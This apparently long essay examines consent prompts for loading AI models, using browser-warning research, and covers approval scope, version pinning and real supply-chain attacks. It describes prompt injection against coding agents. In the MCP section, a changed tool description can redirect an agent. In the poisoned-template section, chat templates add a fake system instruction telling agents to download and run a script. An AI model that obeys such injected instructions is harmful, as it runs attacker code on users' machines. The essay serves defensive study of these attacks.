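
Browsers showed malware and phishing warnings for sites on a list that Google maintained, and those sites were almost always dangerous. Certificate warnings can mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection, but they also appear when a site's owner lets a certificate expire or misconfigures the server. An earlier study that Akhawe and Felt cite found that 20% of the thousand most popular sites using encrypted connections triggered a false certificate warning.

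In both browsers, people were much more likely to ignore the certificate warning, which was often wrong, than the malware warning. A prompt about an unsigned model resembles the certificate warning because both appear when the software can't confirm who is behind something, and the reason is nearly always innocent. A prompt that appeared only for models a scanner had identified as malicious would be closer to the malware warning, if the scanner was rarely wrong.

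Accuracy can't explain why Chrome's clickthrough rate for certificate warnings was twice Firefox's. One reason may be that Firefox remembered approvals by default, while Chrome prompted again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who comes across two sites with faulty certificates, leaves the first, and visits the second nine times. For the same behaviour, Firefox would show two warnings and record one clickthrough (50%), while Chrome would show ten and record nine (90%). PyTorch Hub remembers approvals as Firefox did, and Transformers asks again as Chrome did, so their refusal rates wouldn't be comparable either.

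Chrome also blocked people from continuing to some important sites, such as PayPal, when the certificate was faulty. People are probably most careful on such sites, so leaving them out would raise Chrome's clickthrough rate. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers.

Their results also give a reason to doubt refusal rates from artificial experiments. In earlier laboratory studies, people continued past 55% to 80% of certificate warnings in slightly older versions of Firefox, compared with 33% in real browsing. In one of those studies, over 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers had the same reasons to click yes.

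People refused 20% to 45% of these warnings in the laboratory and 67% in real life, which is 1.5 to 3.4 times the laboratory rate. If Anthropic's result were too low by the same factor, the real refusal rate for dangerous commands would be about 20% to 46%. This is a guess, because Firefox's wording had also changed between the studies.

People who load models tend to be technical, and skill may not make them more cautious. Among Firefox users, 18.2% of those on Linux continued past malware warnings, compared with 7.1% on Windows. Users of Chrome's experimental nightly version continued past 54.8% of malware warnings, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary version. Among Chrome users, though, those on Linux heeded malware warnings more often than those on Windows. Using Linux is also only a rough sign of skill.

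The study covers only people who agreed to share usage statistics, and they may be less cautious than others. Both browsers have changed since 2013, and Google has redesigned Chrome's warnings.

### Trust in familiar names

People are more likely to ignore a warning about something familiar. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues studied 3,875,758 malware warnings that Chrome showed in January and February 2014. People continued past 25.4% of warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1% of warnings about sites that were new to them.

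To find out why, the researchers showed 870 people online a malware warning for YouTube and one for an obscure blog. Of those asked to imagine themselves in the situation, 37% said they would continue to YouTube and 3% to the blog. Many thought the YouTube warning had to be a mistake. Across all versions of the test, 34% expected their computer to be infected if they continued to YouTube, and 77% if they continued to the blog. Participants didn't seem to realise that attackers can break into a respectable site and use it to spread malware. Attackers can also tamper with a well-known publisher's model, as they did with the Ultralytics package in 2024.

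An attacker who copies a trusted name, as the fake Privacy Filter copied OpenAI's, can benefit from the same habit. The user would reject a correct warning because of what they know about the real publisher. A prompt about an unknown publisher's model should be more effective, since people have no favourable impression to weigh against it.

People sometimes follow warnings even on familiar sites. In February 2013 an attack on an advertising network set off malware warnings on YouTube and ABC News. News outlets reported the problem and advised people to heed the warnings, and the share of all malware warnings that people clicked through fell from 15% to 8%. Some people in the survey also said they would search for news before deciding, but there would usually be no news about a model with a few hundred downloads.

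### How prompts wear out

Habituation is the decline in attention to a prompt that appears repeatedly. Approving a harmless request lets the work continue, while refusing stops it and usually turns out to have been unnecessary. After enough repetitions, people recognise the prompt and approve it before reading what is different this time. The drop from about 17% to about 5% in Anthropic's experiment is what one would expect from habituation.

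Akhawe and Felt found signs of the same thing in Chrome's certificate warnings. The most common warnings, about certificates from issuers the browser didn't trust, made up 56% of the total. People continued past 81.8% of these, and about half of the clickthroughs came within 1.7 seconds. Warnings about expired certificates made up 17.6%. People continued past 57.4% of these, and half of the clickthroughs came within 2.7 seconds.

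This is weaker evidence than an experiment because the kinds of warning differ in more than their frequency. For example, untrusted certificates might occur on sites where security matters less. But Firefox users confirmed every kind of certificate error at a similar rate once they had opened the dialog that lists them, which Akhawe and Felt take as evidence against that explanation.

Browsers can keep warnings rare. When Google tested a warning for public sites without encrypted connections in Chrome 141 in 2025, the median user saw fewer than one a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Google's figures don't include how people responded. Anthropic says Claude Code's manual mode could require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

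Current model-loading prompts are probably closer in frequency to browser warnings than to coding-agent prompts, because few models need custom code. If people were prompted for every unsigned model instead, they would probably refuse less often, at rates closer to those for coding agents, even if they took the first few prompts seriously.

People can also be habituated to a prompt before they first see it. A developer who has approved thousands of agent commands may answer a new yes/no question in the same terminal window just as quickly. None of these studies tested whether the habit carries over from one kind of prompt to another.

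### Most refusals stop something harmless

Even people who read every prompt face a difficulty that comes from the rarity of attacks. Suppose that 1 prompted load in 1,000 is harmful. People refuse 13.6% of the harmful loads, as in Anthropic's experiment, and 3% of the harmless ones, which is the share of all prompts that Claude Code's users reject. Out of a million prompted loads:

- 1,000 are harmful. People refuse 136 and approve 864.
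- 999,000 are harmless. People refuse 29,970 and approve the rest.

People therefore refuse about 220 harmless loads for each harmful one (29,970 / 136). This is because harmless loads are far more common, even though people are more than four times as likely to refuse a harmful one.

The example assumes the 1 in 1,000 figure and combines two others from different settings. The 13.6% comes from paid testers in an artificial environment and the 3% from developers' own projects, and both concern commands, not models. The 3% also includes people who rejected a safe command because they wanted the agent to do something else.

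The calculation can be repeated with other values. Let h be the share of prompted loads that are harmful, r the refusal rate for harmful loads and q the refusal rate for harmless ones. Then

harmless loads refused per harmful load stopped = ((1 − h) / h) × (q / r)

The first part depends on how rare attacks are, and the second on how well people tell harmful loads from harmless ones. Yan's participants refused 59.6% of unwanted actions and 5.9% of necessary ones, so they distinguished the two better than the first pair of figures implies. For the classifier, the table combines the 89% from August with a March test in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

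| Source of the refusal rates | If 1 load in 100 is harmful | If 1 in 1,000 | If 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code testers and users (13.6% and 3%) | 22 | 220 | 2,206 |
| Yan's participants (59.6% and 5.9%) | 10 | 99 | 990 |
| Anthropic's classifier (89% and 0.4%) | 0.4 | 4.5 | 45 |

The rarity of harmful loads matters more here than people's skill at spotting them. Yan's participants were more than four times as likely as Anthropic's testers to refuse what they should have refused, yet if 1 load in 1,000 were harmful, they would still refuse about 99 harmless loads for each harmful one they stopped. In Yan's experiment, 7 of every 18 prompts concerned an unwanted action, and participants refused 142 unwanted actions and about 22 necessary ones. About six in seven refusals were correct, so participants had good reason to pay attention to the prompts.

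The classifier's row looks best because it rarely blocks ordinary commands, but there may be no equally good classifier for models. PickleScan flagged a quarter of the harmless models in tests by Qin and colleagues.

Approving every prompt can be a sensible choice for the user. Suppose 1 load in 1,000 is harmful, the prompt doesn't help users tell which, and a user who refuses a harmless model spends half an hour finding another. Someone who refuses every time then wastes about 500 hours for each attack avoided. That is more than 12 working weeks, and many users would expect to lose less than that from an infected computer.

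But a wrong answer to the prompt can harm people other than the one who gave it. A trojan on a developer's laptop can steal the passwords to a company's servers, and the company's customers may lose their data. An answer that saves the developer time can therefore leave the employer worse off.

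## How the design of a prompt changes the answer

A better-designed prompt could make people refuse more often or help them see which models to refuse. Adherence is the share of people who heed a warning, so a warning with a 70% clickthrough rate has 30% adherence. Comprehension means understanding what the danger is. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019) lists adherence and comprehension as separate goals, and a design can achieve one without the other.

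### Extra steps, pictures and a safe default

In 2013, Chrome users clicked past certificate warnings about twice as often as Firefox users. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested six alternative warnings against Chrome's usual one to find out how much of the gap came from design (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, 2014). Chrome randomly assigned participating users to a version and showed 130,754 of these warnings during ordinary browsing over ten days.

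| Warning | Clickthrough rate |
|---|---|
| Chrome's usual warning | 67.9% |
| The same, with a drawing of a policeman | 68.9% |
| The same, with a drawing of a criminal | 66.5% |
| The same, with a red traffic light | 68.8% |
| Copy of Firefox's warning | 56.1% |
| Firefox copy without its picture of a person | 55.9% |
| Firefox copy in Google's visual style | 55.8% |

The pictures made almost no difference, although the researchers had thought a face might make people feel watched and behave more carefully. The copy of Firefox's warning lowered the clickthrough rate by about 12 percentage points, roughly a third of the gap between the browsers.

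Getting past the Firefox copy took two clicks, but the second click doesn't explain its success, because 98% of the people who made the first click also made the second. Adding "Are you sure?" after the Transformers question would therefore probably stop almost nobody. A more demanding step can stop more people. Firefox's real warning ended with a pop-up that gave more technical information, and 15% of the people who reached it turned back.

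Google then redesigned Chrome's warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, replaced technical terms such as "security certificate" with a short sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit card details. They also gave the safe choice a bright blue button and moved the option to proceed to a grey link that appeared only after users clicked "Advanced". In mid-2014 they tested the new wording with and without the new layout on users of pre-release versions of Chrome.

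| Wording | Layout | Adherence | Warnings shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% | 4,551 |
| New | Old | 32.1% | 4,075 |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% | 4,633 |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% | 4,528 |

The new wording alone added about one point, and the new layout added another 26. The wording may have helped slightly more than this, because the "proceed" button was larger when the new wording appeared in the old layout.

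Google released the grey version to all Chrome users in August 2014. Adherence rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% around the end of the year. The gain probably lasted because most users saw no more than one such warning a month.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the blue button from that of the hidden link. Felt and colleagues cite earlier studies in which hurdles similar to the hidden link added between 2 and 15 points, so the button probably accounts for much of the gain. Transformers already has a safe default, but its message tells users how to skip the question in future, which is like putting Chrome's "proceed" link in the most visible place on the page.

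### Heeding a warning without understanding it

The same team tested whether people understood the new text, using 7,537 answers to one-question online surveys. One question asked what might happen if somebody ignored the warning while checking email. Of the people who saw the new text, 49% correctly chose "A hacker might read your email" over "Your computer might get malware", compared with 38% of those who saw Chrome's old text and the 50% expected from guessing.

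Another question was what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. Only 18% correctly chose bank statements, the same share as with the old text. Most people chose "All of the above", which included documents on their own computer. They did better at judging when a warning was likely to matter, rating the risk higher for paying bills online than for watching movies.

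Adherence nearly doubled, although people understood the threat little better than before. The researchers didn't know which warnings came from real attacks, so they couldn't tell whether the extra refusals were correct.

This matters more for models, because people who refuse a harmless one lose a model they could have used. Suppose a redesign raised refusals from 31% to 58% for both harmful and harmless models. Out of a million prompted loads, 1,000 of them harmful, people would stop 580 attacks instead of 310. They would also refuse about 579,000 harmless loads instead of 310,000, and many would soon look for a way to turn the prompt off.

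### Drawing attention to the deciding fact

People might be better at refusing only bad requests if the prompt drew their attention to the fact that sets those requests apart. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested this in *Your Attention Please* (2013) with software installation, where that fact is the publisher's name.

They hired people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to review three online games. The researchers secretly ran the third site, which displayed an imitation of a Windows prompt to install a Microsoft plug-in. Some participants saw "Microsoft Corporation" as the publisher and others saw "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", spelled with zeros. In all, 2,277 people reached the prompt, and each saw one of 12 designs. Six of them show the pattern:

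| Design | Installed from Microsoft | Installed from the fake publisher | Installed from the fake and couldn't identify its name afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 63% | 61% | 51% |
| Name in yellow on black | 65% | 39% | 32% |
| Moving highlight that leads to the name | 70% | 43% | 34% |
| Moving highlight, plus a five-second wait before installing | 60% | 31% | 15% |
| User must move the mouse across the name | 56% | 36% | 26% |
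| User must retype the name | 60% | 32% | 8% |

With the plain prompt, people installed the fake publisher's software almost as often as Microsoft's. With the other designs, the gap was 20 to 28 percentage points, mostly because fewer people installed the fake publisher's software. Each group had about 100 people, so the small differences among these designs mean little, and the result for the mouse-movement design could be due to chance.

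These designs improved people's judgement as well as their caution. If 1 prompted load in 1,000 were harmful, people who behaved like those with the plain prompt would refuse about 940 harmless loads for each harmful one. With the highlight and the five-second wait, they would still refuse about 590.

Noticing the fake name did not always stop people from installing the software. Of the 31 people who retyped the name and installed the software, 23 could identify the name afterwards. In pilot tests, people who had recognised the misspelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. A prompt that displays a suspicious name should probably also explain what is wrong with it.

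Adding the enforced wait to the moving highlight cut installations from the fake publisher by 11 points and from Microsoft by 10, so the wait seems to have put people off installing in general. But it also more than halved the share who installed from the fake publisher without being able to identify its name, which suggests that some used the time to read.

A longer wait was not worthwhile. In a follow-up with 573 people, a game requested access to either a website cookie or every file on the computer. Lengthening the wait from five seconds to ten cut approvals of the dangerous file request from 27% to 19%, but it also cut approvals of the harmless cookie request from 36% to 24%. Each of these groups had only about 35 people.

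### Which designs survive repetition

Those participants saw the prompt once. Refusals can fall sharply with repetition, as they did among Anthropic's testers. To test the effect of repetition, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people in another experiment dismiss the same box for two and a half minutes. The text in the highlighted field then changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. Only 14% of people with a plain box followed it immediately. Yellow on black, which had worked well in the installation prompt, did no better, at 15%. The rates were 59% with the moving highlight and wait, 58% with the mouse movement, and 73% with retyping.

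Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues varied how many times people saw the box before the text changed in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014). Busse, Fahl and colleagues repeated part of that experiment in *Replication* (2019). The table gives the share of people who followed the new instruction the first time it appeared.

| Times seen before the change | Plain box, 2014 | Plain box, 2019 | Mouse movement, 2014 | Mouse movement, 2019 |
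|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

In the 2014 results, the mouse movement seemed almost immune to habituation. Its benefit clearly faded in the replication, but after 20 showings it still worked more than twice as well as the plain box.

Another way to keep people's attention is to use polymorphic warnings, which look different each time they appear. Brain scans suggest why this might help. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply by the second time people saw a warning, according to the abstract in Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015). In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that people became less habituated to changing warnings than to ordinary ones.

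In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed in appearance, with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. Attention to both kinds fell over the week and partly recovered overnight, but it fell less for the changing ones.

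The researchers then tested behaviour by having 102 students install apps on their own phones for three weeks, from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. The students had passed a quiz on the rule that they should reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as recording sound at any time. At the start, they rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, this had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same and 76% among those whose warnings changed.

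Changing the warning's appearance prevented about two-thirds of the decline. Since everyone had learned the rule, the remaining decline probably came from inattention or indifference rather than confusion. Students saw about five warnings a day, and more than a third were about risky apps, so the effect might be weaker where nearly every prompt is harmless. Changing the look of a model-loading prompt could also make it harder for users to recognise a fake one.

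### A distinct look and fewer prompts

A developer could be habituated to a prompt they have never seen because it resembles others. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested this with 600 people who classified pictures of Batman as photographs or cartoons. Some saw a security prompt after the first picture, and others saw it only after dismissing 14 routine browser notifications.

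When a security prompt asking for the person's location looked like the notifications, about 25% of people approved it at first sight and about 46% approved it after the notifications. Approval of a prompt to install a browser extension rose less, and that rise is less certain. The researchers found no rise for two prompts that looked different, one to save a program and one to open a spreadsheet containing macros. People rarely approved those two anyway, so other differences between the prompts may have contributed to the result.

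The "[y/N]" question in Transformers looks like those of many other terminal programs, so a distinct look seems worth having.

Software can also show fewer prompts. In *"Shhh...be Quiet!" Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome*, Engedy, Porter and colleagues (2021) studied requests from websites to send notifications, which made up 74% of all permission prompts in Chrome. People on desktop computers granted 10% of them. Google designed a quieter prompt and used a list of disruptive websites to help decide when to show it. In a test covering more than 40 million users and 100 million prompts, the new prompt cut unnecessary actions by up to 30% and changed the share of requests granted by less than 5%.

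That test measured interruptions and didn't show that people made safer decisions. A quiet prompt would also be a poor choice for a model that might be hostile. But model-loading software could skip many prompts, for example when the expected publisher has signed every file that will run.

### What people need to know when they load a model

The most useful fact for a prompt to show is probably whether the expected publisher signed the model. In their main experiment, Busse and colleagues tested a prompt that named the signer. They told 1,236 people to open messages signed by the University of Bonn and reject those signed by "Unknown". Some could earn up to 50 cents but would lose it all if they opened a message signed by "Unknown".

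This threat reduced the share of wrong answers by 12 to 14 percentage points. Among people without the mouse movement, seeing 20 initial prompts for genuine messages instead of one raised that share by 16 points. The mouse movement cancelled nearly all of that rise. But every version of the prompt named the signer, so the experiment can't show how much the name helped. Unlike many people who load models, the participants knew which signer to accept and had no task besides checking signers.

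A prompt could also list the files that would run and explain what they could do. File names alone don't help much, because an attacker chooses them, but the list could show how many files would run, how large they are, and whether any come from another repository. The list would be reliable only if the software ran exactly those files, and the Skops flaws show that it might not.

If the user has approved the model before, the prompt could show what has changed since then. This gives people less to read and something specific to judge, which may partly explain why Claude Code's users reject plans much more often than commands. Wu and colleagues' finding about developers who look at line-by-line changes is also consistent with this, although those developers may simply have been more careful.

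It is unclear whether anyone has tested a prompt like this on people loading AI models. The evidence above comes from browsers, installers and phones, and much of it is more than ten years old.

### An illustration: redesigning the Transformers question

The prompt below is an invented, untested example. A user loads a model they have approved before, but an attacker has broken into the publisher's account and replaced a file. The loader has a record of the expected signer from the earlier approval.

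```
STOPPED: this model is not signed by its usual publisher

Usual signer:    Northfield Lab
Signer today:    nfield-models

Loading the model would run 2 Python files on this computer.
They could read your files and use the network.
  modeling_reader.py       CHANGED since you approved it
  tokenization_reader.py   unchanged

Press Enter to stop. Nothing will run.
To continue, type the name of today's signer:
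```

Each change from the current question has some evidence behind it:

| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Stopping takes one key, and the message no longer explains how to turn the question off | The new Chrome layout of Felt and colleagues raised adherence from 32% to 58% |
| The heading explains the problem with the signer | 23 people in the experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues could identify the fake publisher's name but had installed its software anyway |
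| The user types a name instead of "y" | After heavy repetition, 73% of people who had to retype the text noticed a change, compared with 14% who saw a plain box |
| The prompt doesn't look like an ordinary yes/no question | In the experiment by Vance and colleagues, habits carried over to prompts that resembled routine notifications |
| The 15-second limit is gone | Busse and colleagues found that 30 seconds was barely enough to read their first prompt carefully |
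| One question covers the configuration, tokenizer and weights | Showing a prompt more often made people less likely to notice a change in it |

Plain wording has the weakest support, since Chrome's new text barely changed what people did. Wording can also make people overconfident, as the name safe_mode may have done. The wording is still worth improving, because people who want to decide carefully need accurate information.

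The redesign would help much less with an unsigned model from an unfamiliar publisher, because the loader would have no usual signer to compare. Nearly every model on a public hub would also show "Signer today: nobody".

The installation experiment gives a rough idea of the possible benefit when there is a suspicious name to notice. People refused the fake publisher's software 39% of the time with the plain prompt and 68% of the time when they had to retype the name. At those refusal rates, a gate with the invented coverage of 0.8 and enforcement of 0.95 would stop about 30% and 51% of harmful loads. These estimates are probably optimistic, because each participant saw the prompt only once and the fake name contained an obvious clue.

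The new prompt could annoy people into writing trust_remote_code=True into their programs, and some harmful loads would then no longer produce a prompt. If this happened to about 42% of the loads that now reach a prompt (1 − 0.39 / 0.68), the gate would be back at 30% and the gain would be lost. Retyping also took people longer than any other design in the installation experiment, so a loader should probably require it only when the signer is wrong, not for every unsigned model.

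## When an approved model changes

A loader can warn a user that a file has changed only if it kept a record of what the user approved. Many loaders keep no record, or record only a name. Publishers often change their models, for example to correct a chat template, and an attacker who takes over a publisher's account can change them too. Whether the loader prompts the user again after a change depends on what the first approval covered.

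### Name, publisher or exact version

Suppose that on Monday a developer approves "reader", a model from a fictional publisher, Northfield Lab. On Tuesday the lab corrects the model's chat template. On Thursday an attacker with the lab's stolen password adds code that copies files from users' machines. On Friday the attacker uploads a second model from the same account.

| The approval covers | Tuesday's correction | Thursday's attack | Friday's new model |
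|---|---|---|---|
| The model's name | Loads, no question | Loads, no question | New question |
| The publisher | Loads, no question | Loads, no question | Loads, no question |
| Monday's exact version | New question | New question | New question |

Existing gates differ in what an approval covers. PyTorch Hub's trusted list identifies repositories by name. NVIDIA's list of safe publishers covers anything those publishers upload. In a program that always loads the same model, trust_remote_code=True covers whatever version is in the repository when the program runs. If users can choose the model, it covers every repository on the Hugging Face Hub.

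Approval by publisher is the type of approval most exposed to a stolen account. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* describes a campaign that spreads password-stealing software through skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend a coding agent. The security firm AIR Security counted 487 public repositories with the malware on 26 November 2026. Hundreds were copies of well-known skills uploaded by other accounts, so checking the publisher could have caught them. But 20 belonged to a legitimate developer whose access token the attackers had stolen, and anyone who had approved that developer would have received the malware without being prompted.

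Approval by exact version catches all of this, but it requires far more prompts. A developer who uses 20 components that each change six times a year would answer 20 prompts in total under approval by name, and another 120 every year under approval by version. If one update in 1,000 is hostile, the developer would see a hostile one about every eight years, after roughly a thousand harmless ones.

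When users approve a model by name or publisher, the gate doesn't prompt them again for updates, so its coverage falls. Suppose a quarter of harmful loads arrive as updates to something the user has already approved. Coverage then drops from the illustrative 0.8 to 0.6. With enforcement of 0.95 and refusal of 0.3, the gate stops about 17% of harmful loads instead of 23%.

### An agent extension that changed after approval

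Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, had this problem with its extensions. A project can include a file that lists extensions, each with a name and the command that starts it. They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Cursor prompted the user the first time it found a new extension, but it then remembered the approval by the extension's name alone. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, demonstrated an attack in four steps:

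1. Somebody with write access to a shared project adds an extension whose command does nothing harmful, such as printing a word.
2. A colleague opens the project, sees the prompt and approves the extension.
3. The attacker keeps the name but replaces the command with one that gives the attacker remote control of the machine.
4. The colleague's copy of the project updates, and Cursor runs the new command without a prompt. It does so again each time the colleague opens the project.

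The researchers, from the security firm Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but the researchers found in tests that any change to an extension's entry, even an added space, now brings up the prompt again.

This ties the approval to the entry's text, but an entry can start a program stored elsewhere. In the researchers' demonstration, the changed entry started a script called shell.bat. If the entry had started a harmless version of that script from the beginning, the attacker could later have rewritten the script without changing the entry. A prompt that depends on the entry's text would presumably not reappear.

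Asking about every change also produces false alarms. MCP tools come with descriptions, which the agent's model reads to decide how to use them, so a changed description can slip instructions to the agent. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* describes an ordinary update, from version 1.4.2 to 1.5.0, in which the maintainer rewords three descriptions. A system that compares hashes raises three alerts that look the same as alerts about an attack. trackr.live suggests sending a change for routine re-approval if the version number also changed, and treating it as an emergency if not. That would catch an attacker who leaves the version number alone, but one who controls the publisher's releases can raise it too.

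### Revision pinning

Revision pinning fixes a download to one version of a repository. Hugging Face keeps repositories in Git, which gives every version a 40-character identifier calculated from the files and their history. A developer who puts this identifier in the program's revision setting gets the same files on every load. Without it, the library looks up the newest version.

Pinning keeps the approved version in place until somebody decides to look at a new one, and that person can then compare the two. Because updates don't trigger prompts, pinning avoids most of the 120 questions a year in the example above.

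A pin has to use the full identifier, because publishers can move a tag or branch name to a different version. The security blog infosecge describes servers that fetch models on a schedule. If the servers follow a tag, a publisher can replace the model under that tag and they will load the replacement without anybody noticing. Custom code from a separate repository needs its own pin, which users set in Transformers with code_revision.

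Pinning a model keeps the same version in use even if that version is bad. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) therefore advises teams to inspect a model first, record its version identifier and SHA-256 hash, share exactly that file, and inspect every new version.

Pinning a model to one version also blocks corrections. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, lists the version history of one model by a prolific volunteer known as TheBloke, and one update is labeled "Corrected the Chat template". Someone who had pinned an earlier version would still have the faulty template and might blame the model for poor answers.

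Missing updates usually matters less for models than for the software that loads them. The flaws that let code run without permission were in the loaders, so Zaban and Shani advise people to upgrade Diffusers and to consider pinning the models. A pinned model mostly misses quality improvements, although it can also miss security fixes to its custom code.

### Code that changes after consent

Loading a model involves several downloads, which should all come from the same version. Transformers reads the configuration first and notes which version it came from, so that it can fetch the other files from that version. But in July 2026 Zaban and Shani disclosed that some parts of the library fail to pass the version to the function that fetches custom code. The function then looks up the newest version again. If the publisher has changed the repository in the meantime, the library runs a different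 version from the one the user agreed to run.

When Transformers downloads the new file, it prints a warning that names the file, advises the user to check it for added malicious code, and suggests pinning a revision. The library then runs the code without waiting for an answer, before the user can follow the advice. The wording would also suit an ordinary update, so people who regularly see it have little reason to suspect an attack.

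The flaw works only against people who have already allowed custom code, and the attacker must control a repository they trust. Such an attacker often wouldn't need the flaw, because if a program doesn't pin its models, the attacker can replace the code and wait for the next load.

The flaw gives attackers a way to hide. Zaban and Shani describe a trusted publisher who occasionally adds malicious code, then immediately removes it and deletes it from the repository's history. A few downloads would include the code, but anyone who inspected the repository later would find no trace of it.

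The flaw could also affect a careful user who reads the code before answering yes. The prompt comes between the two lookups, so the gap could last as long as the user takes to answer, up to 15 seconds. In Diffusers, where a similar flaw involved no prompt, the gap was about 0.3 seconds.

Hugging Face's security team acknowledged the flaw. Zaban and Shani list a fixed version of Diffusers but not of Transformers, which leaves pinning as the main protection. A stronger fix would make the library stop when the code differs from the version the user approved, as Cursor now does with its extensions.

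### Clean templates that later turned harmful

In November 2026 an attacker on Hugging Face updated two models in a way that no consent prompt covers. Düzgün, who found and first reported the models, calls the campaign Mir2k after the account behind it. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the account created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and were named after models people were expecting, probably to attract searches. The other two offered "uncensored" GGUF models, which refuse fewer requests than the originals.

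From the start, both files had a trojan hidden at the end, but the attacker did not add the command for unpacking it to the templates until 26 November. Later that day, the attacker replaced the templates again, with a command that searched the user's whole profile for the model instead of looking in one fixed place in the Downloads folder.

People who downloaded the files before 26 November had the trojan on their disks without the trigger. Pinning that version would have kept the harmful template from reaching them, but the trojan would have stayed in the file. Someone who read the template before approving that version would have found nothing harmful in it and still approved a file that contained the trojan.

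ThreatRoundup describes a later change only for the two Mir2k models. The other three models came from an account called timdedid. Whenever the user's message contained the words "What is", their templates added a fake system instruction for coding agents to download and run a script.

**No code-trust prompt covers a chat template.** The trust_remote_code prompt applies to Python files, and weights_only to pickle files. Düzgün explains that programs such as llama.cpp run templates in a restricted engine with no Python behind it, and that these attacks didn't need to escape it. The templates only added text to the model's input, as templates normally do.

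Avoiding GGUF doesn't solve the problem, because models with safetensors weights have the same kind of template in a separate file. But an attacker couldn't hide the trojan at the end of a safetensors file, because the loader rejects files with extra data there.

Users of the Mir2k models pasted the command into a terminal themselves, so they saw no consent prompt about the model between the new template and the trojan. With the timdedid models, a coding agent might have asked before running its command, unless the user had given standing approval for such commands.

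Hugging Face and LM Studio had known about this kind of attack for more than a year. Pillar Security (2025) reported it to both in June 2025. It says their responses indicated that they did not consider it a flaw in their platforms and left users to vet the models. Users could easily miss a harmful template, because an attacker can make the hub's page show a clean one while the downloaded file contains the harmful one.

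Prompting for every template would hardly help. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* examined GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that nearly all of them include a template. A prompt that appeared only when a template differed from the approved one would be much rarer, and it would have alerted anyone who had loaded the earlier version to the change of 26 November. Users can also avoid the need for a prompt by giving the loader a template they have reviewed, in a separate file, instead of using the one inside the model, as ThreatRoundup advises teams to do. Later changes to the model's own template then have no effect.

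People or automated systems downloaded the five models another 379 times after Düzgün published the report on 27 November. Hugging Face had removed the repositories by 29 November, after a total of 2,807 downloads, according to 黃. The removal didn't affect copies hosted elsewhere. On 29 November, KIberblick found that Ollama still offered a file, downloaded 173 times, with the same hash as one of the timdedid models.

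A team that waited a week before accepting any update would have avoided the new Mir2k templates, because the repositories were gone within three days. But that depended on luck, since Düzgün's scan took place on the day the templates changed. A one-week delay would not stop an attacker's change that went unnoticed for a month.

### Updates that come without a question

Browsers and operating systems now include AI models, which their vendors usually update without asking. Chrome has Gemini Nano, a small Google model that runs on the user's computer. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser downloads the model when code first calls a Chrome AI function that needs it, such as the summariser, then updates and removes it automatically in the background.

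In a discussion started by Ellis (2025), Thomas Steiner of Google wrote that users "won't know when an update has happened". He added that Google deliberately hides the model's version from websites' scripts, though developers can look it up on a special page in the browser. Installing Chrome amounts to accepting whatever version of the model Google sends later, which is the broadest form of approval by publisher.

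There is a good security case for updating Chrome's built-in model without asking users. Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* reports Google's statement that the model powers features such as scam detection without sending users' data to the cloud. Scammers change their methods, so a detector that needed permission to update would fall behind on the computers of people who put it off. Many people don't act when updates depend on them, as the slow spread of the Transformers repairs showed. A prompt about a new Gemini Nano would also give users nothing to judge, and it would add to the prompts they have learned to click through.

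Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist and privacy campaigner, objected in That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* that Chrome puts a 4 GB file on people's disks without asking and downloads it again if they delete it. A reporter found the file on their own computer and confirmed in Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* that Chrome never prompts for it.

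For a time, people couldn't refuse the model even if they knew about it. In *How to disable the browser from downloading model files*, vvanglro hulk (2025) reported that the model returned after they turned off every related setting and deleted the folder. Steiner replied that there was no way to prevent this. Google has since added a setting that prevents the download, in February 2026 according to TweakTown's *Google Chrome silently downloads a 4GB AI model on your PC*. Particle News reports that administrators of Windows 11 computers can block the download with a policy.

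Hanff objects mainly to the first download. Google could meet that objection by asking users once whether they want the model, and still deliver later updates silently. The new setting is a weaker answer, because only people who know about the model will look for the setting. But it removes the model, so people who say no aren't left with an old version that gets no security updates.

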